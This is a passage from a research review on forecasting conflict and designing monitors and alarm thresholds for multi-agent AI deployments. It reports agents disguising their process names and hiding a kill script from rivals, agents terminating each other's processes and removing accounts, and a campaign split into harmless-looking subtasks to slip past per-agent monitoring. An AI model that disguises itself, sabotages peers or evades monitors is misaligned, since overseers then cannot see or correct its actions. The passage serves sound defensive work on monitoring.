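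In a sample of 100 pairs, the majority vote of three volunteers was correct 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A statistical model that used politeness and the type of opening comment was right 61.6% of the time, and adding the scores of an existing toxicity classifier raised this to 64.9%.

Conversations that began with direct questions, or with sentences starting with "you", were more likely to end in an attack. Thanks, greetings and hedges such as "I think" were more common in those that stayed civil. When the future attacker had opened the conversation, the other editor's reply also tended to contain more second-person pronouns. The editors' experience and whether they were anonymous predicted attacks no better than chance.

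A moderator has a harder task, because they have no pair of conversations to choose between and cannot know when a conversation will end. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, built CRAFT, the first forecaster for this situation. They trained a neural network to generate replies, using a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations, then retrained it on labelled ones to estimate, after every comment, the risk of an attack. CRAFT raises an alarm as soon as the estimate passes a threshold.

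CRAFT was right about 66.5% of Wikipedia conversations. Its correct warnings came an average of three comments before the attack, and more than half came at least three hours before. But it flagged 44% of the conversations that stayed civil.

Getting models to warn earlier has been difficult. In *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) changed a model's training so that it would warn earlier. Accuracy fell only a little with clean data, but performance dropped sharply with noisy data.

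*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models under identical rules on 19,578 conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Half of the conversations ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness. The most accurate model, a 2024 language model called Gemma2 9B, classified 71.0% of the conversations correctly, and its correct warnings came about four comments before the removed one. Some of those warnings may have been reactions to rudeness that had already begun, because nobody checked that the earlier comments were civil.

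People who use such systems still complain mainly about too many false alarms. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) therefore examines how people decide when to raise an alarm. Nine volunteers read conversations one comment at a time and chose after each comment whether to raise the alarm or read on. After each conversation, they learned whether they had been right.

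| Forecaster on ChangeMyView | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Civil conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% |
| Gemma2 9B with deferral | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| People, second round | about 70% | 55.6% | 15.6% |

The volunteers matched the best model's accuracy with less than half its false-alarm rate, but missed almost half the attacks. They improved between the first and second rounds, though 84 conversations are too few to measure their performance precisely.

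Kim and colleagues concluded that people hold back when they expect tension to subside, and they gave Gemma2 a similar rule. When Gemma2's estimate passes the threshold, a language model writes ten possible next replies. If more than seven of them would each bring the estimate back below the threshold, the system waits for the real reply.

Deferral substantially reduced false alarms, but mostly by missing more attacks. When Kim and colleagues instead raised the threshold until the false-alarm rate was the same, they still caught 66.8% of attacks, 1.6 percentage points fewer than with the simulated replies. The gain from simulated replies is small but real, because Kim and colleagues chose the higher threshold using the test data, which gave it an unfair advantage.

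Part of the evidence for human foresight may also be a statistical effect. The model's estimate of tension fell after 61% of its own alarms but only 24% of the volunteers'. The model raises an alarm when this estimate is high, and an estimate that is high partly by chance will tend to fall at the next comment. The volunteers did not use the estimate to decide when to raise an alarm, so their alarms would show less of this effect.

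Accuracy of about 70% may be close to the best possible from the text alone, since people did no better than the model. But the largest model Tran and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters, so current models might do better. These scores all come from tests in which half the conversations turned hostile. Where attacks are rare, most alarms would be false even at the same error rates.

### Task failure in teams of AI agents

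Forecasts for teams of AI agents concern a different event, the failure of a shared task. For example, a search agent may return the name of the wrong town, which a second agent accepts and a third puts in the final answer. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to stop the team when the decisive error appears, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have allowed the task to succeed.

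The researchers first collected about 2,300 logs of agent teams working on mathematics, coding and general tasks such as web research. Some of the failures occurred naturally, and for these the researchers used a vote among language models to identify the step containing the decisive error. To produce the rest, they inserted an error into a successful run, let the agents continue from there, and kept the result only if the task then failed.

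The first stage of training used pairs of logs that differed by one step. One log stopped just before the decisive error, where the right response was to continue, and the other included the error, where the right response was an alarm. The second stage rewarded the model for identifying the correct step and the responsible agent, with partial credit for a nearby step.

In the test, the model read the log so far after each step. It identified the step with the decisive error in 59.5% of failed runs and raised an alarm in 2.4% of successful ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general model, identified the step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised alarms in 43.2% of successful ones. AgentForesight does not need a fixed share of the log, but it can detect the error that will cause a failure only after that error appears in the log.

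The low false-alarm rate probably would not hold in ordinary use. The researchers kept a successful run only if it contained no invalid tool calls and every step stayed on course. This made sense for training, but it also removed runs in which agents made a mistake and recovered, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. For the same reason, a conflict monitor tested only on perfectly peaceful pairs of agents would look better than it is.

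Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ProMAS*, try to raise the alarm before the error, by predicting what kind of step comes next. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model converts the conversation so far into a list of numbers, and the system subtracts the previous step's list to get the change that the latest step made.
2. The system sorts these changes into a limited number of types.
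3. From past logs, it counts how often each type followed each other type in failed and in successful runs.
4. During a new run, it estimates the probability of each type for the next step and averages the corresponding failure rates.
5. It raises an alarm if the resulting risk is both high and rising sharply, or if it is extremely high.

Suppose the last step was of type A. In past logs, type B followed A 30 times in failed runs and 10 times in successful ones, a failure rate of 75%. Type C followed A 5 times in failed runs and 45 times in successful ones, a rate of 10%. If the system expects B with a probability of 0.6 and C with 0.4, the risk is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.49. (The real system also adjusts the rates for rare combinations.)

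ProMAS correctly identified the step with the error in 22.97% of cases, after reading an average of 26.79% of the log. An earlier monitor, MASC, reached 21.62% after reading 42.19%, and random guessing reached 14.36%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 148 logs, which would mean ProMAS found 34 errors and MASC found 32.

ProMAS read only 27% of the log, but the remaining 73% is not necessarily early warning, because a system that raises the alarm too soon also reads very little. ProMAS did not pick the right step more than three quarters of the time. The benchmark, Who&When, contains only failed runs, so the result also doesn't show how often ProMAS would interrupt a successful one.

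AgentForesight scored 57.7% on Who&When, and Zhao and colleagues list 31.9% for a specialised tool that reads the entire log, but the two results aren't comparable. The percentages that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report for different models cannot all come from the same number of logs, so they probably counted only the logs in which a model had raised an alarm. Even the untrained version of their model scored 36.6% by this measure, more than the specialised tool.

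A much simpler approach uses fixed rules. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a team of three agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Their monitor warned if, for example, the agents repeated an action, stopped finding new information or had several tool errors in a row.

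The team produced a usable answer in 98 runs and failed in 67. The monitor issued a warning in 56 of the failed runs, and on average 58.1% of the tokens in those runs came after the first warning. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the cost of a run depends on how many it uses. An operator would often have had time to act before most of that cost was incurred.

However, stopping every run at its first warning would have been a mistake. Judging by Li and colleagues' totals, the monitor also issued warnings in 27 of the 98 runs that went on to produce a usable answer, a false-alarm rate of about 28%. Only 12 of the 30 usable answers that the researchers checked were correct, though.

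Li and colleagues suggest redirecting the agents instead, for example by telling them to try a different search. When they tried this on ten tasks, the share of tokens used after a warning fell to 30.4%, from 63.8% in earlier runs at the same difficulty. But the 30.4% figure comes from a single failed run with a warning, so it is almost no evidence of how well redirection works.

### Which information was useful

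The past level of violence is the hardest predictor to beat once a conflict is under way. Similarly, players' early contributions in the Honduran contribution game predicted their later ones. A count of recent hostile acts is therefore a sensible baseline for agents, but it cannot predict the first act.

The content of conversations and news reports can help forecast escalation at that stage. The words of the first exchange in a conversation gave some warning of an attack several comments later, and Mueller and Rauh used newspaper topics to forecast conflict in countries with no recent violence. Forecasts based on content are less accurate, though.

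The order of comments added only a few percentage points to CRAFT's accuracy. When Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil shuffled the comments in both training and testing, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65% on Wikipedia and from 63.4% to 59.5% on ChangeMyView. A version that used only the latest comment reached 64.9% on Wikipedia, so CRAFT had mostly learned to recognise tense comments there rather than how an argument develops.

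ProMAS offers some evidence that, in agents' logs, the change between steps matters more than the state of the conversation. On the automatically generated part of the benchmark, its accuracy fell from 24.75% to 16.83% when the researchers gave it the state instead of the change. If that part contains 101 logs, as the percentages suggest, the difference is eight logs. Timing has the weakest record, since the law of shrinking intervals has not been shown to distinguish a growing conflict from a random cluster of attacks.

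### Would the methods transfer to conflict?

Two agents in conflict may both be doing exactly what they were told, unlike a team that fails at a shared goal. In the invented feud over the payment form, each agent succeeded at its own task whenever it undid the other's work. No single outcome counted as success for both, so there was no decisive error in the sense that AgentForesight uses.

Researchers could avoid this problem by defining success for the whole system, for example as an episode in which no agent loses access and no data disappears. The decisive step would then be the earliest one at which a different action could still have led to success. That is close to a definition of an intervention point, and training on pairs of logs from just before and just after it seems promising. The logs could come from Anthropic's contest over a shared backend.

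ProMAS would be harder to adapt. It works on a single conversation in which agents take turns, while agents in conflict may act simultaneously and keep separate logs. Predicting the next type of action, as it does, is still attractive because an alarm has to come before a lockout. A useful version would need much higher accuracy and testing on harmless runs.

The fixed rules would transfer most easily to interacting agents. Li and colleagues' monitor already checks for actions that alternate in an A-B-A-B pattern, and two agents would produce that pattern if one kept installing a program and the other kept restoring the old version. The monitor would have to compare actions across agents, and it would also flag harmless maintenance, such as the Wikipedia bots' repeated updates to redirects.

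Agents in conflict may also hide what they are doing, as some of Anthropic's maths agents did when they disguised the names of their processes. A team that makes an honest mistake has no reason to hide it from its monitor, so a classifier trained on honest mistakes could miss deliberate sabotage, even if the effects were similar. Before relying on such a classifier, an overseer should check that it beats a simple count of how often each agent has recently stopped, deleted or reversed another's work.

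## Monitoring agent deployments and setting alarms

A monitor needs a log that links every act to the agent it affected, so that it can count how often each agent has stopped, deleted or reversed another's work. It can then compute indicators from the log and raise an alarm when one crosses a threshold. Researchers have published several designs for monitoring groups of agents, but nobody appears to have tested one on conflicts between agents. A company that wants such an alarm today has to assemble it from parts and choose the threshold itself.

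### What to record

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) reviews 90 studies and sorts logging methods by whether they observe a whole run, each call to a model or tool, or the communication between agents. A log of communication alone would miss many conflicts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, reports that companies still rarely connect their agents on purpose. The agents are more likely to interact through shared documents, calendars and code, where they can overwrite each other's work without exchanging a message. The monitor should therefore keep a history of each shared object as well as of each agent.

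Every entry needs the agent, the target and the time. Some events need further details:

| Event | What else to record |
|---|---|
| Write to a shared file or setting | The version the agent had read, the version it replaced, and whether it restored an earlier one |
| Process ended | Who started it and who ended it |
| Permission or account change | Who lost or gained access, and to what |
| Lock taken or released | Whether the agent holding it is still running |
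| Message about another agent | Any accusation, explanation, apology or proposed truce |
| Request for a human | The question, and when somebody answered |
| New instruction from a person | Which agent received it and what changed |

Monitoring systems should take an agent's identity from the operating system, not from names the agent chose. In the contest Anthropic staged over a shared backend, Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program report itself as the TypeScript version, so a rival's script would mistake it for the rival's own. Opus 4.8 gave its kill script a random, harmless-looking name so the others could not find it by searching. A record of which account started each process would expose both disguises if the agents had separate accounts. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent a lasting identifier linked to a named person responsible for it.

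Wang and colleagues distinguish recording tools built into the agent's software from those that intercept its requests to other systems. Interception is probably safer for detecting conflict, because an agent that fakes a command's result in its own transcript can't change what the operating system recorded. The log has to be stored where the agents can't write to it.

Some details in the table help rule out innocent explanations. An agent may spend seconds or minutes generating an action after it reads a file, and the file can change in the meantime. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) calls the result stale generation. For example, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight booking. Another agent then changes the date to 21 June, but the first one still books the flight for the 14th. If a similar delay leads an agent to overwrite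 a file, it can appear to have deliberately reversed a change that it never read. The version number shows whether the agent had read the change.

In Khan's trials with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred at rates of 1%, 35% and 100% on three kinds of work. These differences show that the problem depends heavily on how agents share their work. The figures don't measure how common it is in ordinary use, because Khan designed the workloads with the lowest and highest rates to produce extreme results.

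Locks can mislead in a similar way. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supplied outdated or contradictory information. Even the leading models failed more than 58% of the closing steps, often because they forgot to release a shared lock or hand over a task. An agent waiting for a locked file cannot tell a forgotten lock from obstruction. A monitor should count a held lock as hostile only if the holder keeps it after receiving a request to release it.

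### From events to indicators

A log of the invented feud over the payment form might look like this. The severity scores, also invented, measure how much each act limits what the other agent can do.

| Time | Agent | Act | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Update agent | Installs the new version | 1 |
| 9:04 | Payment agent | Restores the old version | 1 |
| 9:06 | Update agent | Reinstalls the new version and adds a script that repeats the installation | 2 |
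| 9:09 | Payment agent | Restores the old version, deletes the script and blocks write access | 5 |
| 9:11 | Update agent | Stops the other agent's processes and removes its account | 10 |

By 9:09, severity had grown fivefold over three replies, or about 1.7 times per reply. A full loop contains two replies, so the loop gain was about 2.9. The payment agent had also undone the update twice, the second time after its own change was undone. These signs and the permission change would all have been available two minutes before the lockout.

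The loop gain estimate depends on the severity scale. If somebody had scored the loss of write access as 3 instead of 5, the gain at 9:09 would have been 2.1. That is still well above one, but in a milder exchange a similar change could move the estimate across the threshold. A company should fix its scale in advance and check whether different people give the same acts similar scores.

Six indicators can be computed from such a log:

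| Indicator | How to compute it | Evidence | Status for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal reversals | Count undo, restore, undo sequences on one target, with no new instruction in between | Looser counts on Wikipedia mostly flagged maintenance | The strict count is untested |
| Reply gain | Divide the severity of each reply by that of the act it answers, then multiply around the loop | Matched the two booksellers' rising prices | Untested |
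| Branching ratio | Estimate how many further hostile acts each one triggers | Established for aftershocks | Untested on conflicts, and needs about 100 acts |
| Recovery time | Time the return to normal after a small disturbance | Rose before thresholds in yeast and a lake | Ordered simulated towns as expected, but forecast nothing |
| Severity reached | Take the highest score so far | Measures damage directly | A poor guide to the outcome, since most Mythos 5 feuds ended in a truce |
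| Rule-breach rate | Divide breaches by opportunities, for each agent and for the group | In Honduras, a group's recent giving predicted who would stop giving | Untested on breaches |

Reciprocal reversals and severity are probably the best choices for a first monitor because they need few events and an engineer can check them by reading the log. The branching ratio and recovery time are better suited to a weekly review of a large system.

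The branching ratio can still distinguish between streams of events that have the same average rate. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of trading systems, simulates streams that all average two events per second. When each event triggers an average of 0.3 others, the events are spread almost evenly. At a ratio of 0.9, they come in bursts that reach 20 to 30 per second, separated by long gaps. Two groups of agents could likewise have the same number of hostile acts per day even if a single act starts a long chain in only one of them.

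Ordinary conversation between agents can inflate the ratio. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) found that agents in simulated email networks replied unnaturally quickly, and warns that waking them all at fixed intervals may inflate activity further. A monitor should therefore exclude friendly replies from the count and check whether bursts coincide with scheduled jobs. Swings in the economy can similarly distort a ratio estimated from monthly counts of company failures, according to *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026).

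### Patterns between agents

The payment agent's log looks routine when read alone. The agent restored a working version, removed a script that kept breaking the form, and tightened the permissions on a folder. The update agent's log also looks routine until its last entry. The conflict between the agents becomes visible only when someone merges the two logs by timestamp.

Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude divide a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out without triggering Anthropic's monitoring. Anderson also cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors fail against this tactic when they follow each agent separately. Anderson knows of no current monitoring protocol that does otherwise.

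Human supervisors also have difficulty seeing the whole interaction on their screens. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of two linked workflows that together use a sequence of eleven tools. One agent's display shows three tools and another's shows four, but no display shows the full sequence. The paper adds that many dashboards give reading a file and running a system command the same prominence, so a supervisor may not notice which entries are dangerous.

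Joining every log is hard to scale because 50 agents form 1,225 pairs, but most of those pairs share nothing. Reid and colleagues suggest drawing a graph of which agents exchange information, and a company could extend it to agents that write to the same files or share the same limits. The monitor then has to analyse only the connected agents. This includes groups of three or more, because a group can be unstable even if every pair in it is stable.

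Who can join the logs depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- **One organisation runs every agent.** It can require a common format and read everything.
- **Several organisations work under shared rules,** as sellers do in an online marketplace. Each company has full records of its own agents, but only the marketplace operator, or another body the members appoint, is in a position to combine them.
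- **Agents meet on the open internet.** No operator stands between them, so nobody is in a position to collect the whole record.

Reid and colleagues call the blind spot in the marketplace case a population-scale monitoring gap. They propose closing it with compulsory incident reports and shared monitoring that combines data from all the companies. To trace an incident from one company to another, they recommend shared identities and a common log that reveals tampering, in which each company signs the entries for its own agents. Signing commits the company to its account, which makes it easier to hold somebody responsible for a false entry later, though it doesn't prove that an act took place.

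A company can measure its own agents' reply gain without a shared log, because it has records of what they received and sent back. But it can't measure how far the effects spread beyond its direct partners. Suppose its agent slightly delays a supplier's agent, which then cancels an order with a third company. The first company has no record of the cancellation. If the third company's agent then retaliates against someone else, the escalation can grow without the first company learning that it took part.

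### Published designs compared

The broadest recent design, from Reid and colleagues, covers logs, identities, interaction graphs and "circuit breakers" that slow or pause agents when activity passes a limit, and it specifies who can operate each one. They advise keeping the trigger conditions secret so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. But the framework only lists possible controls. Reid and colleagues don't measure how many conflicts these would catch, and they let each organisation choose which to use.

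In *Conflict as Telemetry for Illegible AI*, LaPosta proposes a much slower monitor. It treats recurring reversals, requests for exceptions, repeated rework and blame as early signs that an organisation no longer understands how its agents reach decisions. A team maps the chain of decisions in the affected workflow, looks for steps that nobody can explain, traces each one to an owner and updates its instructions and tests. LaPosta considers the method to have failed for that workflow if the time needed to explain an incident has not fallen by 30% after two rounds.

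That condition is a strength, although LaPosta reports no trial. The method would suit a monthly review better than a live alarm. LaPosta expects it to work least well when conflict comes from scarce resources. Scarcity was part of the problem for Anthropic's maths agents, which shared a directory and a limit on requests.

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, AAMAS, May 2026) describes a failure detector that is fast enough for live use. The detector records when agents start and finish, each call to a language model and each use of a tool. A neural network trained on more than 2,000 normal runs of an application learns to compress and then reconstruct this record. If it reconstructs a new run badly, the run is unusual, and the system raises an alarm. Each decision takes 0.057 seconds on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for the fastest language-model judge the researchers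 tried.

The detector's accuracy varied greatly with the type of failure. It caught 94% of attacks that used false instructions on a web page and flagged 6% of normal runs. When the researchers planted false information in an application's database, it caught 61% of the affected runs but flagged 65% of normal ones, which is worse than guessing. The researchers did not test conflicts between agents. A conflict in which agents end processes and repeat installations might be easy to detect because it changes how long runs take and how many tools they use, but an unfamiliar, harmless task would change those too. The detector may also need retraining after an application is updated.

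Khan's method gives the strongest guarantee, but for a much narrower problem. Khan defines four ways in which agents can act on out-of-date or inconsistent information, and provides machine-checked proofs that the method's detectors find exactly the cases that fit these definitions. The guarantee assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input, which is often untrue in deployment. Khan also reproduced a case in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one update silently erased another.

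Preventing these errors may be better than detecting them. In Khan's tests, a system that rejected a write if the information behind it had changed used about 8% more tokens on one type of work and had no measurable overhead in most comparisons. Locking the data in advance raised token use to as much as 2.3 times the normal level. Neither method would stop an agent that reads the latest version and then overwrites it on purpose.

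The designs fit together fairly well. A company could use Khan's checks to remove accidental overwrites from the log, fixed rules to catch serious actions such as removing an account, and a learned detector for anything unusual. The company would still have to decide how much evidence should trigger an alarm, which depends largely on how rare escalation is.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose one session in 1,000 escalates, and a monitor flags 90% of the sessions that escalate (its sensitivity) and 5% of those that don't (its false-alarm rate). Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 escalate and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the other 99,900, so only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, are real.

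In general, if p is the share of sessions that escalate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

| Monitor | Real alarms per 100,000 sessions | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 5% false alarms | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 90% sensitivity, 0.1% false alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Average results of Solomon and colleagues (76.8% and 26.7%) | 77 | 26,673 | 0.3% |

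The last row shows how a balanced test can overstate the reliability of alarms. Half of the runs Solomon and colleagues tested contained a failure, and about three quarters of the alarms were correct. If the error rates stayed the same but only one run in 1,000 contained a failure, about one alarm in 350 would be correct. They also had a language model review each alarm, which cut false alarms by roughly 60%, but that would still leave more than 10,000 false alarms in 100,000 runs.

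At a company with 10,000 sessions a day, the monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 510 alarms a day, which would take people 51 hours to review at six minutes each. With a 0.1% rate, it would raise 19 alarms, which would take about two hours. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and adding reviewers or pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds it. They also suggest adding known failures to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch, because tired reviewers start to approve things by reflex.

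One way to reach a 0.1% false-alarm rate is to add a second check. If the first monitor flags 5% of harmless sessions and the second flags 2% of those, both flag only 0.1%. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Anderson advises running monitors on a different model from the agents, ideally one from a different family. A fixed rule based on system logs would differ even more.

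A company can also raise the share of its alarms that are correct by monitoring only sessions in which conflict is possible. If one in ten sessions between agents that share a workspace escalates, about two thirds of the alarms from the monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would be correct. The company can do this with the same detector and a list of which agents share which resources.

Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless sessions, even if none of them triggers an alarm. Solomon and colleagues had only 100 normal runs in each test set. A company can collect enough data by running its monitor silently for a few weeks, as long as the data includes heated sessions that later calmed down.

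### Detecting a rise with CUSUM

An hourly count can miss a gradual rise because no single hour may stand out. The cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds up small pieces of evidence over time.

Suppose two agents normally commit 0.1 hostile acts a minute, or one every ten minutes, and the operator wants an alarm if the rate rises to 0.3. Each act is three times as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to a score. The passing of time counts the other way, because a quiet minute is less likely at the higher rate by a factor of e^(−0.2). Each minute therefore subtracts 0.2. If x is the number of acts in the latest minute,

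new score = max(0, old score + 1.10x − 0.2)

The score cannot go below zero, so a long calm period doesn't delay a later alarm. At the normal rate, the score tends to fall by 0.2 − 0.11 = 0.09 a minute and stays near zero, but at the higher rate it tends to rise by 0.33 − 0.2 = 0.13 a minute. With a threshold of 3, the alarm should come after about 3 ÷ 0.13, or 23 minutes. The true average is a little shorter, around 20 minutes, mainly because the floor at zero limits how far the score can fall early on.

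At this threshold, a pair of agents behaving normally would also set off a false alarm every five or six hours. Raising the threshold to 5 would lengthen that interval to about two days, but the average detection delay would grow to around 35 minutes. Even at that threshold, monitoring a hundred pairs would produce about 50 false alarms a day.

These figures assume that acts occur independently at a steady rate. Hostile acts tend to trigger replies, so they come in clusters even when the system is stable, and clusters push the score up. False alarms would then be more frequent than calculated. An operator should choose the threshold by replaying logs from ordinary weeks and use a separate normal rate for busy periods such as software releases.

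CUSUM is also too slow for a short feud. In the payment-form log, the score would pass 3 only at 9:11, with the act that removed the account. A simple rule on permission changes would have raised the alarm two minutes earlier. Adding severity to the score would help somewhat, but a simple rule is better for rare, serious acts, and CUSUM is better used to detect a slow increase in minor ones.

### When an alarm justifies action

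A threshold should depend on what happens after the alarm. Let p be the probability that a flagged session will escalate if nobody acts, and H the harm it would then cause. An intervention costs C and prevents a share e of that harm. The expected loss is pH without the intervention and C + p(1 − e)H with it. Acting is better when the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to

peH > C, or p > C ÷ (eH)

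An operator should intervene when the expected harm prevented outweighs the downsides of intervening, including delays to useful work and any damage the intervention might do.

Suppose an escalated feud would cost a company $50,000. The other figures below are also invented.

| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Worthwhile if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause both agents for ten minutes | $50 | 50% | 0.2% |
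| Call an engineer | $400 | 80% | 1% |
| Shut both down and restore from backup | $10,000 | 100% | 20% |

An alarm that is right 1.8% of the time would justify a pause, or calling an engineer if that were the only option, but it would be far from enough to justify a shutdown. Even the 0.3% share calculated from the results of Solomon and colleagues would just about justify a pause, if the detector worked equally well on conflicts and reviewers didn't have to read every alarm.

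The operator should compare each available response with the next cheapest, not only with doing nothing. Calling an engineer costs $350 more than a pause and prevents another 30% of the harm, or $15,000, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of escalation is above about 2.3%. A shutdown costs $9,600 more than an engineer and prevents another $10,000 of harm, so the operator would have to be 96% sure of escalation. A monitor with these responses needs at least two thresholds, a low one that pauses the agents automatically and a higher one that calls an engineer.

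Reversible responses should have lower thresholds, partly because they usually cause little disruption and partly because the disruption from a mistake ends once the operator lifts them. Pausing a harmless agent might delay its work by ten minutes, while deleting its files by mistake may disrupt the company for months. A pause also gives the monitor or an engineer time to gather more evidence before choosing a response that is harder to undo.

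If the agents aren't paused while the monitor waits for more evidence, p rises as the signs of a feud become clearer, but e falls because there is less left to save. It is therefore often best to act while the alarm is still more likely to be false than true.

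## Points at which an intervention can stop escalation

An operator's best response to a conflict depends on how far it has escalated. Early on, changing what the agents know or can do may be enough. Later, the operator has to stop agents that are already attacking each other and then repair the damage.

| Stage | Possible actions | How they work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | Compare tasks, assign owners, limit permissions | They remove the cause or rule out the worst acts | Setup time and less collaboration |
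| First friction | Share instructions, make agents read messages, favour forgiving replies | They correct the belief that the other agent is hostile | Delay and some risk of exploitation |
| Retaliation loop | Slow or pause everyone, appoint an arbiter, call a human | They buy time and replace retaliation with a decision | Interrupted work |
| After serious harm | Remove access, restore a saved state | They limit further damage and undo some of it | Lost work, and possibly a new round of conflict |

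Most experiments on AI agents concern the first two stages. Much of the evidence on the later stages comes from monkeys, people and a few incidents.

### Before the agents meet

The simplest check is to read the agents' instructions side by side. Anyone who knew that the payment form depended on an old version of a program would have seen that an order to update every program could break the form. The operator could have kept a separate copy of the old version for the form and let the other agent update everything else. The company would then have to maintain an outdated program, which is a fairly small burden. The operator should also compare the resources the agents use, because comparing instructions won't catch every conflict. Anthropic's maths agents had compatible tasks but fought because they shared a directory and a request limit.

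Sometimes there isn't enough of a resource for everybody, and the operator has to decide who goes first. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this and other remedies in four simulated settings. Each user had a separate agent, and the agents shared something scarce. In all four settings, the agents achieved less as a group than a single agent that served every user, but the remedy that helped was different each time:

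| Setting | What the agents shared | A remedy that helped | Results for Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | A budget for using AI models | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value | Beat the single agent with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Code release | Time on test machines | A lead agent, a stated order of priority and a decision to drop the last item | 97% of the best possible value for both, up from 81% and 78% |
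| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | Stricter booking instructions | 95% and 92% of cases resolved, up from 71% and 65% |
| Group orders and bookings | One cart or reservation | A block on checking out with unread messages | Rescued 73% and 62% of failed attempts, compared with 46% and 30% for a plain rerun |

In the code release, four users each wanted a bug fix merged before a deadline, and the test machines couldn't process all four in time. On their own, the agents rarely put the most valuable fixes first. Once Opus 5 agents knew the release manager's priorities, they did about as well without a lead as with one, so knowing the priorities probably mattered more than having a lead. The 97% figure comes from only five runs of each of three scenarios. The remedy also works by choosing one user's fix to leave out of the release.

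Another option is to give every shared file an owner and let only the owner change it. An Anthropic experiment suggests that avoiding conflict this way means giving up much of the collaboration. Groups of up to 80 agents worked together to build a computer game. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files and abandoned many of their changes when these clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and got most of it accepted. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents chose to work separately, so the experiment doesn't directly test an ownership rule.

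Limiting agents' permissions can keep a conflict between them reversible, though it doesn't prevent the conflict. If neither agent on the payment server could have changed the other's access, they would have gone on installing and removing the same program until an engineer noticed. Reid and colleagues explain that the software that runs an agent can enforce such limits by holding certain actions until somebody approves them. The time spent on approvals depends on how often agents need those actions for legitimate work. If they make 40 permission changes a day for such work and each approval takes three minutes, somebody will spend two hours a day approving them.

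### Making one agent responsible for the whole

Agents may also ignore a problem because it falls outside their own task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in teams of one manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model. In one task, the team had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost limit that made this goal impossible. The researchers measured whether the finished program favoured the safety goal or the cost limit.

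Teams sacrificed safety more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the program of an agent working alone. Across five models, the changes below improved on the ordinary team by these amounts:

| Change | Gain in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) |
| Published safety specification | 15 points |
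| Named safety lead | 26 points |
| Specification and lead together | 32 points |
| One agent instead of a team | 24 points |

The lead was an ordinary programmer that also had to make sure the whole system met the safety goal, and it could change any file to do so. Combining the specification with the lead was the only remedy that worked reliably across all the models. Mutual critique didn't reliably help, whether the programmers reviewed each other, had dedicated reviewers or submitted their work to the manager, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

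Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and to fix the harm they found. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, a single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. The specification hardly affected these behaviours, but it seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same combination was the most reliable, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap.

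In the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did telling programmers to report concerns to the manager. A general instruction to "report any conflict" may therefore be a weak safeguard, because agents have to notice the conflict and see reporting it as their responsibility. The monitor should raise the alarm itself instead of relying on agents to report.

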